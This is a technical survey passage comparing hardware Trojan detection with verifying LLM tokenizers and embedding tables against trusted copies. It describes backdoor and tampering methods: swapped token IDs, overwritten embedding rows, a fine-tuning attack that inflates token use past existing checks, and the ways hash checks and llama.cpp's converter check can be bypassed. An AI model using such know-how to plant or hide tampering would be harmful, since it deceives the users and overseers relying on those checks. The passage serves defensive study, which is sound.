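Three of Jin and Makris's four Trojans were comparators that changed a signal when two others matched. Each was the size of four simple logic gates, or 0.13% of the circuit, and the method detected them in every altered chip. The fourth was a counter that monitored a signal without changing it. It was the size of 24 gates but was harder to detect, because it only put a slight load on a wire and added no gate to any path. They concede that the method needs more work for Trojans like this. Detection therefore depends on how much a Trojan disturbs the quantity being measured, which need not correspond to its size.

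Vaikuntapu and colleagues object that measuring so many paths would take too long on a large chip. Jin and Makris used a circuit equivalent to only 3,147 simple gates.

### Photographing a chip and matching it to its design

Engineers can also look at the circuit itself. The golden reference is then the layout file that the designer sent to the foundry.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on four real chips from successive generations of manufacturing technology (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, or nm). A smaller number means a more tightly packed circuit. A "red team" made ten changes per chip at random positions, and a "blue team" had to find them without knowing what or where they were. The red team made the changes in the design files, as All About Circuits reported, because nobody can add a cell to a finished chip. This doesn't affect the comparison,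 since the blue team only had to find where the file and the chip differed.

The cells are in the bottom layer of a chip, underneath the wiring, so the blue team photographed them from the back. They milled away most of the silicon there, dissolved the rest with a chemical and imaged the exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched the pictures together, then mirrored and rotated the result and corrected a slight distortion from the stitching to align it with the layout. It then cut out a small picture of every cell and labelled it with the cell type that the layout specified for that position.

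To find added cells, the software searched the gaps between working cells. The layout fills these gaps with filler cells, which compute nothing. Working cells contain vias, vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots, so bright dots in a gap suggest that someone added a working cell there.

To find replaced cells, it compared each cell's picture with a reference picture of the same cell type. If the cells looked too similar to tell apart this way, it compared only the positions of their vias.

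| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

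The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The software also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, which is few enough for people to check by eye. A threshold of three standard deviations, which wrongly rejects 27 sound cells in 10,000, would have raised about 9,200. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms.

The blue team found changes far smaller than side channels can detect. A single cell among 1.5 million is much smaller than the limit of one ten-thousandth of the chip. Photographs can also show a Trojan regardless of how rare its trigger is. But the inspection destroys the chip and gives no certainty about any other, so Agrawal and colleagues combine destructive inspection of a few chips with measurements of the rest.

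All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues suggested using better microscopes and software, but that may not be enough, since some of the cells might look alike even in good images.

### Different cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues used the same images to find out which it was. They aligned up to 50 pictures of each cell type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. Random noise differs from picture to picture, so this largely removes it and leaves the pattern that belongs to the cell. They then compared all pairs of cell types that have the same width but different functions. (A wider or narrower cell would not fit in the gap.)

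The similarity score is the share of vias that match in position. In one example, two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 of them line up, which gives a score of 0.75. A score of 1 means the via patterns are the same.

Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. One pair each on the 90 nm and 40 nm chips and five pairs on the 28 nm chip scored 1, while the highest score on the 65 nm chip was 0.97. Nearly all the most similar pairs compute opposite results. A typical example is a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which swaps 0 and 1.

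The 28 nm images were noisy, but cleaner images would still not distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places. According to Dorschel and colleagues' counts, the nine cell types in the five identical pairs occur about 9,600 times on the 28 nm chip. An attacker could invert any of these cells without this kind of image comparison detecting the change.

The backdoor in the Ibex processor took only two swaps in the 28 nm version and three in the 65 nm version. Dorschel and colleagues did not manufacture either chip, but they could tell what the microscope would show because the cells come from the libraries in the image collection. This backdoor has no trigger, so a test that attempted a forbidden operation would reveal it. A version with a trigger would need many more swaps.

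They also built an improved detector. The original one flagged a cell that looked too different from the reference for its type. The new one flags a cell if another type fits its vias clearly better than the type given in the layout. A stray bright spot makes a cell fit every type slightly worse, so it seldom changes which fits best. Tested on the red team's replaced cells, the two detectors compare as follows:

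| Chip | Missed, original | Missed, improved | False alarms, original | False alarms, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The improved detector misses nothing. Dorschel and colleagues write that it also reduces false alarms on three of the four chips, but their figures show a reduction on only two. It performs far worse on the 65 nm chip because the images contain bright specks that it mistakes for vias. The researchers recommend using both detectors together, since the original also uses other image features.

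A perfect score on 24 randomly chosen replacements is weak evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who chooses carefully. Dorschel and colleagues therefore also tested the ten most similar pairs of cell types from each chip. They took every cell of one type, treated the layout as if it had specified the other type in the pair, and counted how often the detector flagged the mismatch. On the 90 nm chip, it caught almost every swap except in the pair with identical vias, where it missed almost all of them. On the 28 nm chip, it did badly on all five identical pairs and much better on the other five. On the 65 nm chip, it missed around half the swaps in two pairs and about a fifth or fewer in the rest.

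The 65 nm backdoor may therefore be easier to detect than the 28 nm one. Even if the detector misses half of such swaps, it has only about a one in eight chance of missing all three, provided that the misses are independent. An inspector would still have to tell the flagged swaps apart from more than 5,000 false alarms.

The proposed remedy is for designers to tell their software not to use any cell from an identical pair, and to build the same functions from other cells. An attacker can still insert an excluded cell, because the foundry's library still contains it, but it will no longer look like the cell it replaces. Excluding the nine types from the 28 nm design increased its area by only 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%, and worsened its timing by 0.047%. Dorschel and colleagues also want cell library makers to ensure that no two cell types share a via pattern.

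### What a comparison depends on

Side-channel fingerprints and photographs both require a trustworthy reference, a measurement that registers the change a Trojan makes, and harmless variation smaller than that change. Better equipment mainly improves the measurement.

A trustworthy golden chip may be impossible to get. Vakil and colleagues point out that only one or a few foundries can make the most advanced chips, and a customer may trust none of them. Even where a trusted foundry exists, a small batch of reference chips usually costs too much, and a chip from one foundry can't serve as a reference for chips from another because their processes differ. Some researchers therefore do without a golden chip. Vaikuntapu and colleagues, for example, compare similar signal paths on the same chip.

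A layout file is easier to obtain, since the designer already has it, but it does not supply everything the comparison needs. Puschner and colleagues took the name and position of each cell from the layout, but their reference picture for a cell type was simply the first cell of that type that the software found on the chip. This works as long as an attacker changes only a few cells. If someone replaced every cell of one type, the reference picture would show a replaced cell and all the others would match it. Dorschel and colleagues suggest taking the via positions from the documentation of the cell library instead. This would avoid the problem if the documentation can be trusted, but the library usually comes from the foundry, which could itself be the attacker.

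Some changes do not show up in either kind of measurement. Dubrova and colleagues describe a Trojan, designed by Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, that changes only the dopants (the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties) in a few transistors of a random number generator. An attacker guessing a 128-bit random number then has to consider only 2^32 possibilities instead of 2^128. The Trojan adds no gates and moves no wires, so the wiring layers look exactly as they should, and the change is too small to detect through side channels. A microscope can reveal it in the layer where the wiring meets the transistors, but good images of that layer cost sixteen times as much as images of a wiring layer.

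Harmless variation can also grow after engineers have measured it. As foundries improve their processes, their chips gradually become faster than the models they originally gave designers predict. Vakil and colleagues call this process drift and warn that it could help an attacker hide a Trojan. If every signal arrives earlier than the model predicts, a Trojan can slow one down without making it late. Dubrova and colleagues also note that manufacturers are usually allowed to add spare circuitry to raise the share of working chips, so not every difference from the original design is a sign of tampering.

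Dorschel and colleagues recommend protecting the layout file before anyone inspects a chip, with access controls, a record of changes and a check that the file has arrived unaltered. The design is still data at that point, so an exact comparison can reveal a single changed cell, even one that would look the same under the microscope. The check can't detect changes that someone at the foundry makes to the file afterwards.

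## Comparing a tokenizer or embedding table with a trusted copy

A chip designer can make an exact comparison only while the design is still a file. A language model is still a set of files when it reaches the user's computer, so exact comparison is possible at every stage. It requires a trusted copy, meaning files that the user has reason to believe are the publisher's originals. We assume for now that the user has one.

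### Three levels of comparison

The quickest method is to compare hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Identical files have identical hashes, and nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the user needs only the hash of the trusted copy, not the copy itself. If the hashes differ, the files differ, but the hashes don't show where or by how much.

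The user can compare the files field by field to find where they differ. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* describes a tokenizer as a chain of independent parts, any of which a developer can replace without rewriting the others.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Normalizer | Cleans up the text |
| Pre-tokenizer | Cuts the text into chunks, roughly words, that merge rules can't cross |
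| Model | Holds the vocabulary and the merge rules |
| Post-processor | Adds control tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text |
| Decoder | Joins fragments back into text |

tokenizer.json stores these parts separately, along with a list of added tokens, which includes the control tokens. A program can compare the contents of the suspect file with those of the trusted copy, ignoring line breaks and indentation. It can compare vocabulary entries in any order, since each includes its token ID, but it must compare the merge rules in sequence, because earlier rules take precedence. All the tokenizer tampering published so far would show up in the vocabulary, the merge rules or the normalizer.

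The third method is to run both tokenizers on the same sample text and compare the token numbers. This covers everything that affects the input, including the software that loads the files, but only for the text in the sample. It also misses edits that affect only the output, so the comparison should also have both tokenizers turn token numbers back into text. Qwen3-8B has at most 151,936 token numbers, few enough to try every one, whereas no sample can include every possible text.

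Few users compare their tokenizer or embedding table with a trusted copy. Divyanshu writes that the vocabulary is "not usually verified", because security checks focus on malicious code, leaked passwords and changes to the weights.

### Two small changes, worked through

Take a vocabulary of six words, in which someone has exchanged the numbers of "warm" and "cold".

| Word | Trusted copy | Downloaded copy |
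|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 |
| soup | 1 | 1 |
| is | 2 | 2 |
| warm | 3 | 4 |
| cold | 4 | 3 |
| tepid | 5 | 5 |

The two files have the same size, the same six words and the same six numbers, with no duplicates, but their hashes differ. SHA-256 takes too long to calculate by hand, but a crude checksum illustrates the principle. It numbers each letter by its place in the alphabet, adds up the letters of each word, multiplies each sum by the word's token number, and adds up the results. "Warm" is worth 55 and "cold" 34. The trusted vocabulary comes to 698 and the downloaded one to 719. An attacker could swap two words of equal value without changing this total, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent with SHA-256.

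A field-by-field comparison finds two changed lines, "warm" and "cold". Comparing token numbers finds the swap if the sample contains either word. For example, the trusted tokenizer turns "the soup is warm" into 0, 1, 2, 3, but the tampered one turns it into 0, 1, 2, 4. Both produce the same numbers for "the soup is tepid", so that sample doesn't reveal the swap.

Checking whether the downloaded tokenizer can turn a text into numbers and back again can't replace the trusted copy, because the check misses the error in this case. The tokenizer turns "warm" into 4 and 4 back into "warm", since the vocabulary has the same error in both directions.

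The embedding table has not changed. Row 3 still contains the learned numbers for "warm" and row 4 those for "cold", so the hash of the weight file matches the trusted copy's. It would also match after the swaps by Huang and colleagues.

Now suppose that the vocabulary is sound and someone has overwritten one row of the table, which has three numbers per row.

| Row | Word | Trusted copy | Downloaded copy | Distance |
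|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | soup | 2, 0, −1 | 2, 0, −1 | 0 |
| 2 | is | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | warm | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 0 |
| 4 | cold | −2, 2, 1 | −2, 2, 1 | 0 |
| 5 | tepid | 1, 2, 2 | 2, −2, 1 | 4.24 |

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which for row 5 is √(1 + 16 + 1), or 4.24. The old and new rows both have length 3, so a search for rows of unusual length would find nothing, as with the row that Yang and colleagues altered. The tokenizer files match but the weight file does not, and the row comparison shows that the changed row belongs to "tepid".

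A program can easily find the embedding table in a real model's weight files. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* that the common formats begin with a header listing each matrix's name, dimensions and position. A program can therefore hash the table separately to show whether a difference lies in the table or in the other weights.

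### Copies without process variation

Intact copies of a file are identical, unlike Trojan-free chips, which vary from one to the next. Any difference from the trusted copy is therefore abnormal, even a single character in an 11-megabyte tokenizer file, so the comparison needs no threshold.

Unlike the inspection of a single chip, the result also carries over from one copy to the next. A user who has checked one file has checked every file with the same hash. Hugging Face relies on this to save space, storing identical uploads only once. Among 5.69 million model files on the platform, Wang, Lan and colleagues found 1.18 million exact duplicates, about a fifth. A third of all repositories contained at least one file that also existed elsewhere. (A match between two uploads only proves that they are the same. Both could be copies of one tampered file.)

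### Most downloads are not originals

Many people want a modified version of a model rather than an exact copy. Wang, Lan and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, 99.64% of the language models in their count, and they consider this a low estimate because some uploads lack proper documentation. A user who downloads one of these models may have a trusted copy of the base model, but fine-tuning is supposed to change something, so the hashes of their weights won't match even if nobody has tampered with the download.

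| Harmless change | What differs | Comparison that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the tokenizer again | Layout, settings left at their defaults | Field by field, token numbers |
| Correction by the publisher | One or more rules | Exact, with the right version |
| Adding tokens | New entries and rows, and how some text splits | Old entries exactly, old rows one by one |
| Replacing the vocabulary | Most entries and rows | Exact for the tokenizer, with the model it came from |
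| Fine-tuning | Weights, but usually not the tokenizer | Exact for the tokenizer, approximate for the rows |
| Quantizing | Nearly all weights | Approximate for the rows |
| Converting to GGUF | Structure of the file | Token list and merge rules, token numbers |

There seems to be no published count of how often derived models change their tokenizer files, so the evidence on tokenizers consists of individual cases. Wang, Lan and colleagues mention shared tokenizers as one source of duplicates but do not count them separately. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) compares successive model versions by the size of their weight files and the wording of their documentation, and gives configuration files a lower priority.

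### Files saved again, and files corrected

Fine-tuning software often writes a new tokenizer file even if nobody has edited the tokenizer. Since version 4.45, Hugging Face's Transformers library has written each merge rule as two separate fragments instead of a single string with a space between them. llama.cpp's *convert : handle tokenizer merges format from transformers 4.45* adds code that converts the new form back to the old one. The rules are the same, but every line that contains one has changed, so comparing hashes is useless and comparing the files line by line is nearly useless. A program that first converts both files to the same form will find no difference.

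This also explains the file sizes mentioned earlier. With ordinary indentation, the new form takes 29 more characters per rule. Qwen3-8B has about 151,000 merge rules, so the new form adds 4.4 MB, which is the difference between its tokenizer file and that of Qwen3-8B-Base. Llama 3.1 has about 280,000 rules, so the new form adds 8.1 MB, which is the difference between the NousResearch copy and the file in jasonludwig's openly backdoored upload. An ordinary re-save would make that file just as large, so its size is not evidence of tampering.

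The length of a difference is a poor measure of its importance, so someone has to know what the changed setting does. In *Upload tokenizer*, anicolson replaced a tokenizer.json with a version that lacks the line "ignore_merges": false. When this setting is true, any whole word in the vocabulary becomes a single token without going through the merge rules. The software assumes "false" if the line is missing, so deleting it has no effect. Deleting the line would have changed how text splits if the setting had been true.

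Publishers also correct their own tokenizers. In *Align tokenizer with mistral-common*, Rocketknight1 added one line to the files of Mistral-7B-v0.3 to make them match Mistral AI's own software, and the company accepted the change within a week. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* describes a larger case. The company had published one of its 24-billion-parameter models with two descriptions of the same tokenizer, one for its own software and one for Transformers, and the pre-tokenizer rule in the second was wrong. When "The" appeared in single quotation marks, the rule split it into "T" and "he", producing the token numbers 1, 1039, 1084, 1268, 1039 instead of 1, 1039, 1784, 1039.

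Mistral AI found that the error affected less than 1% of tokens, so a small sample of text could easily have missed it. An exact comparison with the publisher's file would also have missed it, because that file contained the error. Since the correction, every unmodified copy of the old file fails the comparison, so the user has to know which version of the model a derived model started from. Mistral AI adds that people who trained on top of the model with the faulty file may have got somewhat worse results, although the effect should fade with further training.

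The correction also caused false alarms. Transformers began warning users about the incorrect rule, and one user complained in the same discussion of seeing the warning "a few thousand times" when loading a Llama 3 tokenizer, which has nothing to do with Mistral.

Old errors also persist in converted copies. *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B GGUF*, the description of a converted model, warns that GGUF files made before Mistral corrected a setting for long texts may still produce degraded output. The setting is unrelated to the tokenizer, but a tokenizer error would persist in the same way because a GGUF file contains its own copy of both.

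Even two long-established copies of the same vocabulary may differ. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) compares the Hugging Face and OpenAI copies of the vocabulary for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. If differences in spaces are ignored, the Hugging Face copy has 41,403 tokens and the OpenAI copy has 41,409, with 41,396 in common. That leaves 7 unmatched tokens in the Hugging Face copy and 13 in the OpenAI copy, more than any published vocabulary attack would need.

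### Added and replaced tokens

Developers add tokens to a vocabulary mainly when the original tokenizer splits text in a particular language or subject into too many pieces. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) extends the tokenizers of Llama-2 and Mistral Nemo by 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. In Standard Arabic, the original Llama-2 tokenizer averages 1.99 bytes of text per token. Adding 1,000 tokens raises the average to 4.25 bytes, and adding 32,000 raises it to 7.53. Comparing the token numbers that the original and extended tokenizers assign to the same Arabic text would therefore show differences nearly everywhere.

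A field-by-field comparison works better. If the developer only added tokens, every old fragment should keep its number, and all the old merge rules should remain in the same order. A swap of "warm" and "cold" would be as visible as before. The old rows of the embedding table also still have counterparts in the trusted copy.

Rows added for new tokens have no counterpart in the trusted copy. Developers usually calculate their starting values from existing rows. In an experiment with Llama 2 7B, *Bit-level BPE* (2025) gives most new tokens a copy of the most similar existing token's row, and gives a few the average of four rows. Someone who knows the method can repeat the calculation and compare the results, but only before further training, which normally changes the new rows.

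A contributor to *The BPE pre-tokenizer was not recognized!*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, recommends checking that the tokenizer, the configuration and the embedding table all have the same number of tokens. As a test for tampering, this would wrongly flag an untouched Qwen model, because Qwen's developers round up the number of rows in the embedding table. It would also miss a swap of two tokens' numbers or an overwritten row, since neither changes the totals.

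Some developers replace the entire vocabulary. *TokAlign++* (2026) gives Pythia, a family of openly documented research models, the tokenizers of other models. Pythia's vocabulary overlaps with Gemma's by only 6%, and with those of Qwen2, LLaMA2 and LLaMA3 by 27 to 33%, but the adapted models keep between 96 and 99% of their original performance. If a developer gives Pythia Gemma's tokenizer, the trusted copy is Gemma's tokenizer, and the two should be identical. A comparison with Pythia's own tokenizer would be pointless. Neither model supplies a trusted copy of the new embedding rows, because those rows exist only in the adapted model.

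### When the weights are supposed to change

Fine-tuning usually leaves the tokenizer unchanged, in which case an exact comparison still works. The simplest precaution is to skip the comparison and use the trusted tokenizer. In the forum discussion, contributors suggest copying the base model's tokenizer files over the fine-tuned model's, provided that nobody has added tokens. Otherwise, the old files would no longer match the embedding table.

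The embedding table itself is harder to check. Wang, Lan and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B from those of three models fine-tuned from it. The differences were small and formed a bell curve around zero, and many weights had not changed. The differences were much larger for three models from the Mistral 7B family, which has almost the same structure as Llama 3.1 8B but was trained separately.

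Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers, changes even fewer weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the changes affect a similarly small share of the weights in every layer and matrix. A single changed weight changes a hash, so exact comparison fails almost as thoroughly as if every weight had changed.

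Fine-tuning therefore reintroduces something like process variation, so the comparison again needs a threshold. A rough calculation shows how well a threshold might work. Wang, Lan and colleagues give standard deviations of 0.015 to 0.05 for the weights of base models and up to 0.02 for the changes made by fine-tuning. An embedding row of 4,096 numbers with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a length of √4,096 × 0.02, or 1.28. The table shows how far various changes would move such a row.

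| Change | Distance from the trusted row |
|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning, about 0.001 per number | 0.06 |
| Quantizing in steps of 0.007 | 0.13 |
| Heavy fine-tuning, about 0.02 per number | 1.28 |
| Replacement by an unrelated row of the same length | 1.81 |

After light fine-tuning or quantizing, a replaced row would be easy to pick out. After heavy fine-tuning, it would be only 1.4 times as far from its original value as neighbouring rows are from theirs. This estimate is optimistic in that an attacker may not need an entirely unrelated row, and a smaller change is easier to hide. It may also be too pessimistic for the published attacks on embedding tables, which use rare words. The standard deviations describe a model's weights in general, but Kurita and colleagues observed that fine-tuning barely changes the rows of rare words. An altered row may therefore stand out better than the table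 suggests, though none of these papers tests this.

The comparison has to be made row by row, because an average over the whole model can hide a change to one row. Wang, Lan and colleagues propose such an average, called bit distance, which is the mean number of differing bits per weight between two models. With a threshold of 4 bits, it correctly classified whether two models belonged to the same family in 93.5% of cases. This can help a user who doesn't know a download's base model find the right trusted copy. But one row of the embedding table holds only about a two-millionth of Qwen3-8B's weights, so even if every bit in it changed, the average would rise by less than 0.00001 bits. Similarly, a hardware Trojan accounts for a smaller share of total power on a larger chip.

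Two kinds of derived model allow better comparisons. An adapter is a small file of additional weights that a program combines with an unchanged base model. In a random sample of 1,742 repositories, Wang, Lan and colleagues found 388 that contained only adapters. Their users can compare the entire base model exactly, but the adapter itself has no trusted counterpart. If someone has only quantized a model, a user with the same software and settings can in principle quantize the trusted copy and compare the results exactly. For the converted Mistral model mentioned above, the user would also need the 1,552 pieces of text that the uploader used to decide which weights to preserve most precisely.

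### The check in llama.cpp's converter

One of the most widely used programs for converting models already compares token numbers. A program that runs GGUF files must split text exactly as the original tokenizer does, so the converter has to recognise the model's pre-tokenizer. llama.cpp's *convert_hf_to_gguf_update.py* prepares this check in three steps:

1. Run the tokenizer of each supported model on one fixed text.
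2. Calculate the SHA-256 hash of the resulting list of token numbers.
3. Store the hash in the converter, together with the name of the pre-tokenizer.

When a user converts a model, the converter runs the model's tokenizer on the same text and looks up the hash. If the hash is not on the list, the converter prints a warning and stops.

The developers chose a text that pre-tokenizers are likely to split differently. It contains long runs of spaces and line breaks, emojis, the digit 3 repeated from one to eight times, words in Khmer, Chinese and Bulgarian, and English contractions with capitals in odd places. It has few ordinary English words. If "warm" and "cold" were exchanged in the vocabulary, the check would miss it because neither word is in the text, and the converter would copy the error into the GGUF file. The check would catch a swap involving "tea", which is in the text.

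The developers did not design the check to find tampering, so this is not a defect. They write that the hash will "hopefully" be unique to a pre-tokenizer, and they leave out two types of tokenizer, including those of Llama 2 and T5. The list is still useful as a record of how much legitimate tokenizers vary. A model from the GLM family has two hashes, next to which a developer has written "why?". The Falcon-H1 family needs four because its models use four different tokenizers, depending on their size.

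The forum discussion mentioned above began with a false alarm from this check. In May 2026, a user fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and could not convert the result. Contributors suspected that the fine-tuning software had changed or lost some tokenizer files. They advised converting the base model with the same software and comparing both the files and the token numbers. They also warned against simply adding the unknown hash to the list. The user added it anyway, naming Qwen's own base model as its source, and the conversion worked. The llama.cpp developers soon updated their list, which suggests that the tokenizer was sound and the list was out of date.

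The episode also shows how such a check can fail in practice. If the check often stops honest users, they learn to get around it. Someone with a tampered tokenizer would see the same warning and could silence it in the same way.

A converted file needs its own comparison, and llama.cpp's developer guidance requires verifying a converted model against the original. For GGUF files, its *llama-gguf-hash* tool calculates a hash for each matrix and another for all of them together. It can check these against a list made from a trusted copy, and the individual hashes show which matrix has changed, such as the embedding table. The developers wrote the tool because a hash of the whole file no longer matches once anyone edits the descriptive metadata at the beginning, even if the weights are intact.

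However, those entries include the vocabulary and the merge rules. Because the tool ignores them by design, it would report success on a GGUF file with a tampered token list. It can therefore verify the embedding table but not the tokenizer. To check both, a user can hash the whole file, if the trusted copy is also a GGUF file, or extract the token list and compare it separately.

### What a matching tokenizer and embedding table leave out

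The tokenizer and embedding table can both be genuine even when the rest of the model has been tampered with. In *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered models by fine-tuning and left the tokenizer unchanged. Their attack exploits the fact that a tokenizer encodes a given text as one particular list of tokens, but many different lists decode to the same text. For example, a model normally outputs "tokenization" as two tokens, but it could output the word letter by letter and the reader would see the same text.

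The fine-tuned models split their answers into unnecessarily small tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured this by feeding each answer back through the original tokenizer and dividing the number of tokens the model had used by the number the tokenizer needed. The ratio was 1.00 for the untampered models and averaged between 1.99 and 2.46 for the fine-tuned models across three sets of test questions.

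| Model | Tokens used per token needed | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 81.3% | 80.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1.99 | 68.7% | 75.4% |
| Falcon3 7B | 2.09 | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 2.23 | 81.8% | 81.6% |

In a test with 50 requests, the altered Llama model used 2.56 times as many tokens as the original and took 2.44 times as long, even though its answers were 10% shorter. Unlike most hardware Trojans, the attack needs no trigger, so every ordinary request uses more tokens and therefore more computing.

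The victim in this scenario is a company that paid a contractor to fine-tune a model. The company can compare the tokenizer exactly and will find that it matches, but it can't check the weights this way because fine-tuning is meant to change them. Verma and Zhang's altered merge rules also roughly doubled the number of tokens, but a field-by-field comparison would reveal the altered rules.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran five existing checks for attacks that waste computing. At least one check flagged 18% of the altered model's answers and 22% of the original's, so the checks did not help to tell the two models apart. None of the five compared the number of tokens used with the number needed, although that comparison clearly separates the altered models from the originals in the researchers' own measurements. A trusted tokenizer is therefore useful for more than checking another tokenizer,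 if the application records token numbers as well as text.

A test that gives plain sentences to the tokenizer also doesn't check the chat template, because Transformers applies the template before the tokenizer runs, as Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* explains. An exact comparison with a trusted copy works for the template too, but the user has to run that comparison separately.

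Finally, the token numbers depend on the software as well as the files. *use_fast=False tokenizer broken* describes a Mistral model whose files Transformers can load in two ways. The first turns ".wizards.NOT.RELEASE.APPLICATION" into four tokens, and the second turns it into eleven because it uses an older splitting rule. vLLM, a program for running models on servers, contains a temporary fix that removes an end-of-text token Transformers adds by mistake. pandora-s's *CVST Tokenizer Badger*, a notice for a Mistral model's page, warns users that the company has not tested the Transformers version of the tokenizer and that it may give incorrect results. These are ordinary software faults, but malicious code could also change the token numbers, or alter embedding values in memory as Yuan and colleagues did, without changing the files that the user has checked.

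The program may not load those files. NVIDIA points out that an attacker can redirect it to a different cache folder, and recommends verifying the tokenizer both in storage and when the program runs.

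## Where the trusted copy comes from

A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but both could still be harmful. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 hash for the tokenizer.json in jasonludwig's openly backdoored Llama model and labels the commit (the saved change) that the file belongs to as "verified". Anyone who downloads the file and calculates its hash will get a match. The label refers to the commit's signature, not the file's contents. A comparison is therefore only as good as the source of the trusted copy, and a source that protects against one attacker may offer no protection against another.

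### Who could have altered the file

In the most ordinary case, a third party re-uploads someone else's model, usually after converting or compressing it. Hugging Face (2026) writes in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that individuals and small groups who do this now determine much of what typical users run. The original is still in the publisher's repository, so users don't need to have kept a copy. They do need to know which repository is the publisher's, because the re-uploader's page shows the hashes of the re-uploaded files.

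Someone who steals the publisher's account can replace the original file. The platform then displays the new file's hash, so the download matches the hash on the page. Unaltered copies survive on the publisher's own disks, with users who downloaded the model earlier, and perhaps in the repository's history. The thief controls that history, however, so only references outside the account are safe. Users who recorded the hash before the theft will notice the change, but later users won't unless someone has posted the old hash elsewhere.

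If an intruder tampers with a model on the user's machine or build system, the publisher's original is untouched, so the user can download a fresh copy as the trusted reference. The reference has to be stored where the intruder can't change it. A list of hashes in the same folder as the model is worthless if the intruder can edit both, and so is a comparison program that the intruder can replace. The intruder may also be an employee. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends audit logs, approval procedures and a division of duties against insiders, while it recommends signed files against attackers in the supply chain.

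If the publisher made the malicious tokenizer, no clean version ever existed to compare it with, just as a chip block bought from a supplier has no golden reference if it was malicious from the start.

With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes make a trusted copy by compiling the published source code, then compare it with the program on offer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, come out identical in continuous tests. This doesn't work for trained models. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that repeating the training, even on clean machines, would not give the same weights bit for bit, so a different hash would prove nothing.

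Even when the publisher is malicious, users can sometimes find a copy to compare against. Many publishers reuse another developer's tokenizer, and that developer's copy can then serve as the reference. If a publisher releases a sound tokenizer first and a malicious one later, the earlier version can be used for comparison. A publisher who sends a tampered version to a single customer risks detection if that customer compares hashes with anyone else, much like a foundry that puts a Trojan in only some of its chips.

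### Pinned versions, published hashes and inventories

Users have four main means of tying a download to a trusted copy. The table shows which attackers each protects against.

| Means | Re-uploader | Thief of the publisher's account | Intruder on the user's machine | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | No | Yes, if pinned before the theft | No | No |
| Hash on the publisher's page | Yes, for unconverted files | Only if noted before the theft | Yes | No |
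| Publisher's signature | Yes, for unconverted files | Yes, if the thief cannot sign | Yes, if checked just before loading | No |
| Component inventory | Only by naming the original | No | No | No |

Pinning a model means requesting one fixed version instead of the latest. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) lists failure to pin as a common defect in software that uses language models, because a program's behaviour can then change without any change to its code. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, the company's software keeps downloaded files in a local cache but fetches a new copy if a file has changed and the program asks for the latest version. A program that doesn't pin its model would therefore download a tampered tokenizer automatically.

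A user can avoid this by specifying a commit identifier, such as the 549387d shown for jasonludwig's file. A branch name such as "main" doesn't work because it moves to each new commit. Pinning a commit also preserves any tampering or honest mistakes already in the files. Someone who pinned Mistral AI's model before the company corrected its splitting rule still has the wrong rule.

Pinning also does not protect against edits to cached files. In October 2025, hanouticelina, a contributor to Hugging Face's software, wrote a command that compares cached files with the checksums on the platform and reports any that are missing on either side. It would detect a locally edited vocabulary, but not one that was tampered with on the platform before it was downloaded, because the cached copy would match the platform's checksum.

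When companies run models on many servers, their security software typically approves a program before it starts, but the program downloads the model afterwards. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) points out that the approved name may lead to different files by the time of the download. Kliukovkin proposes that KServe, a widely used system for running models, check the files against an expected hash as they arrive and refuse to start if they don't match. The proposal was under review in July 2026.

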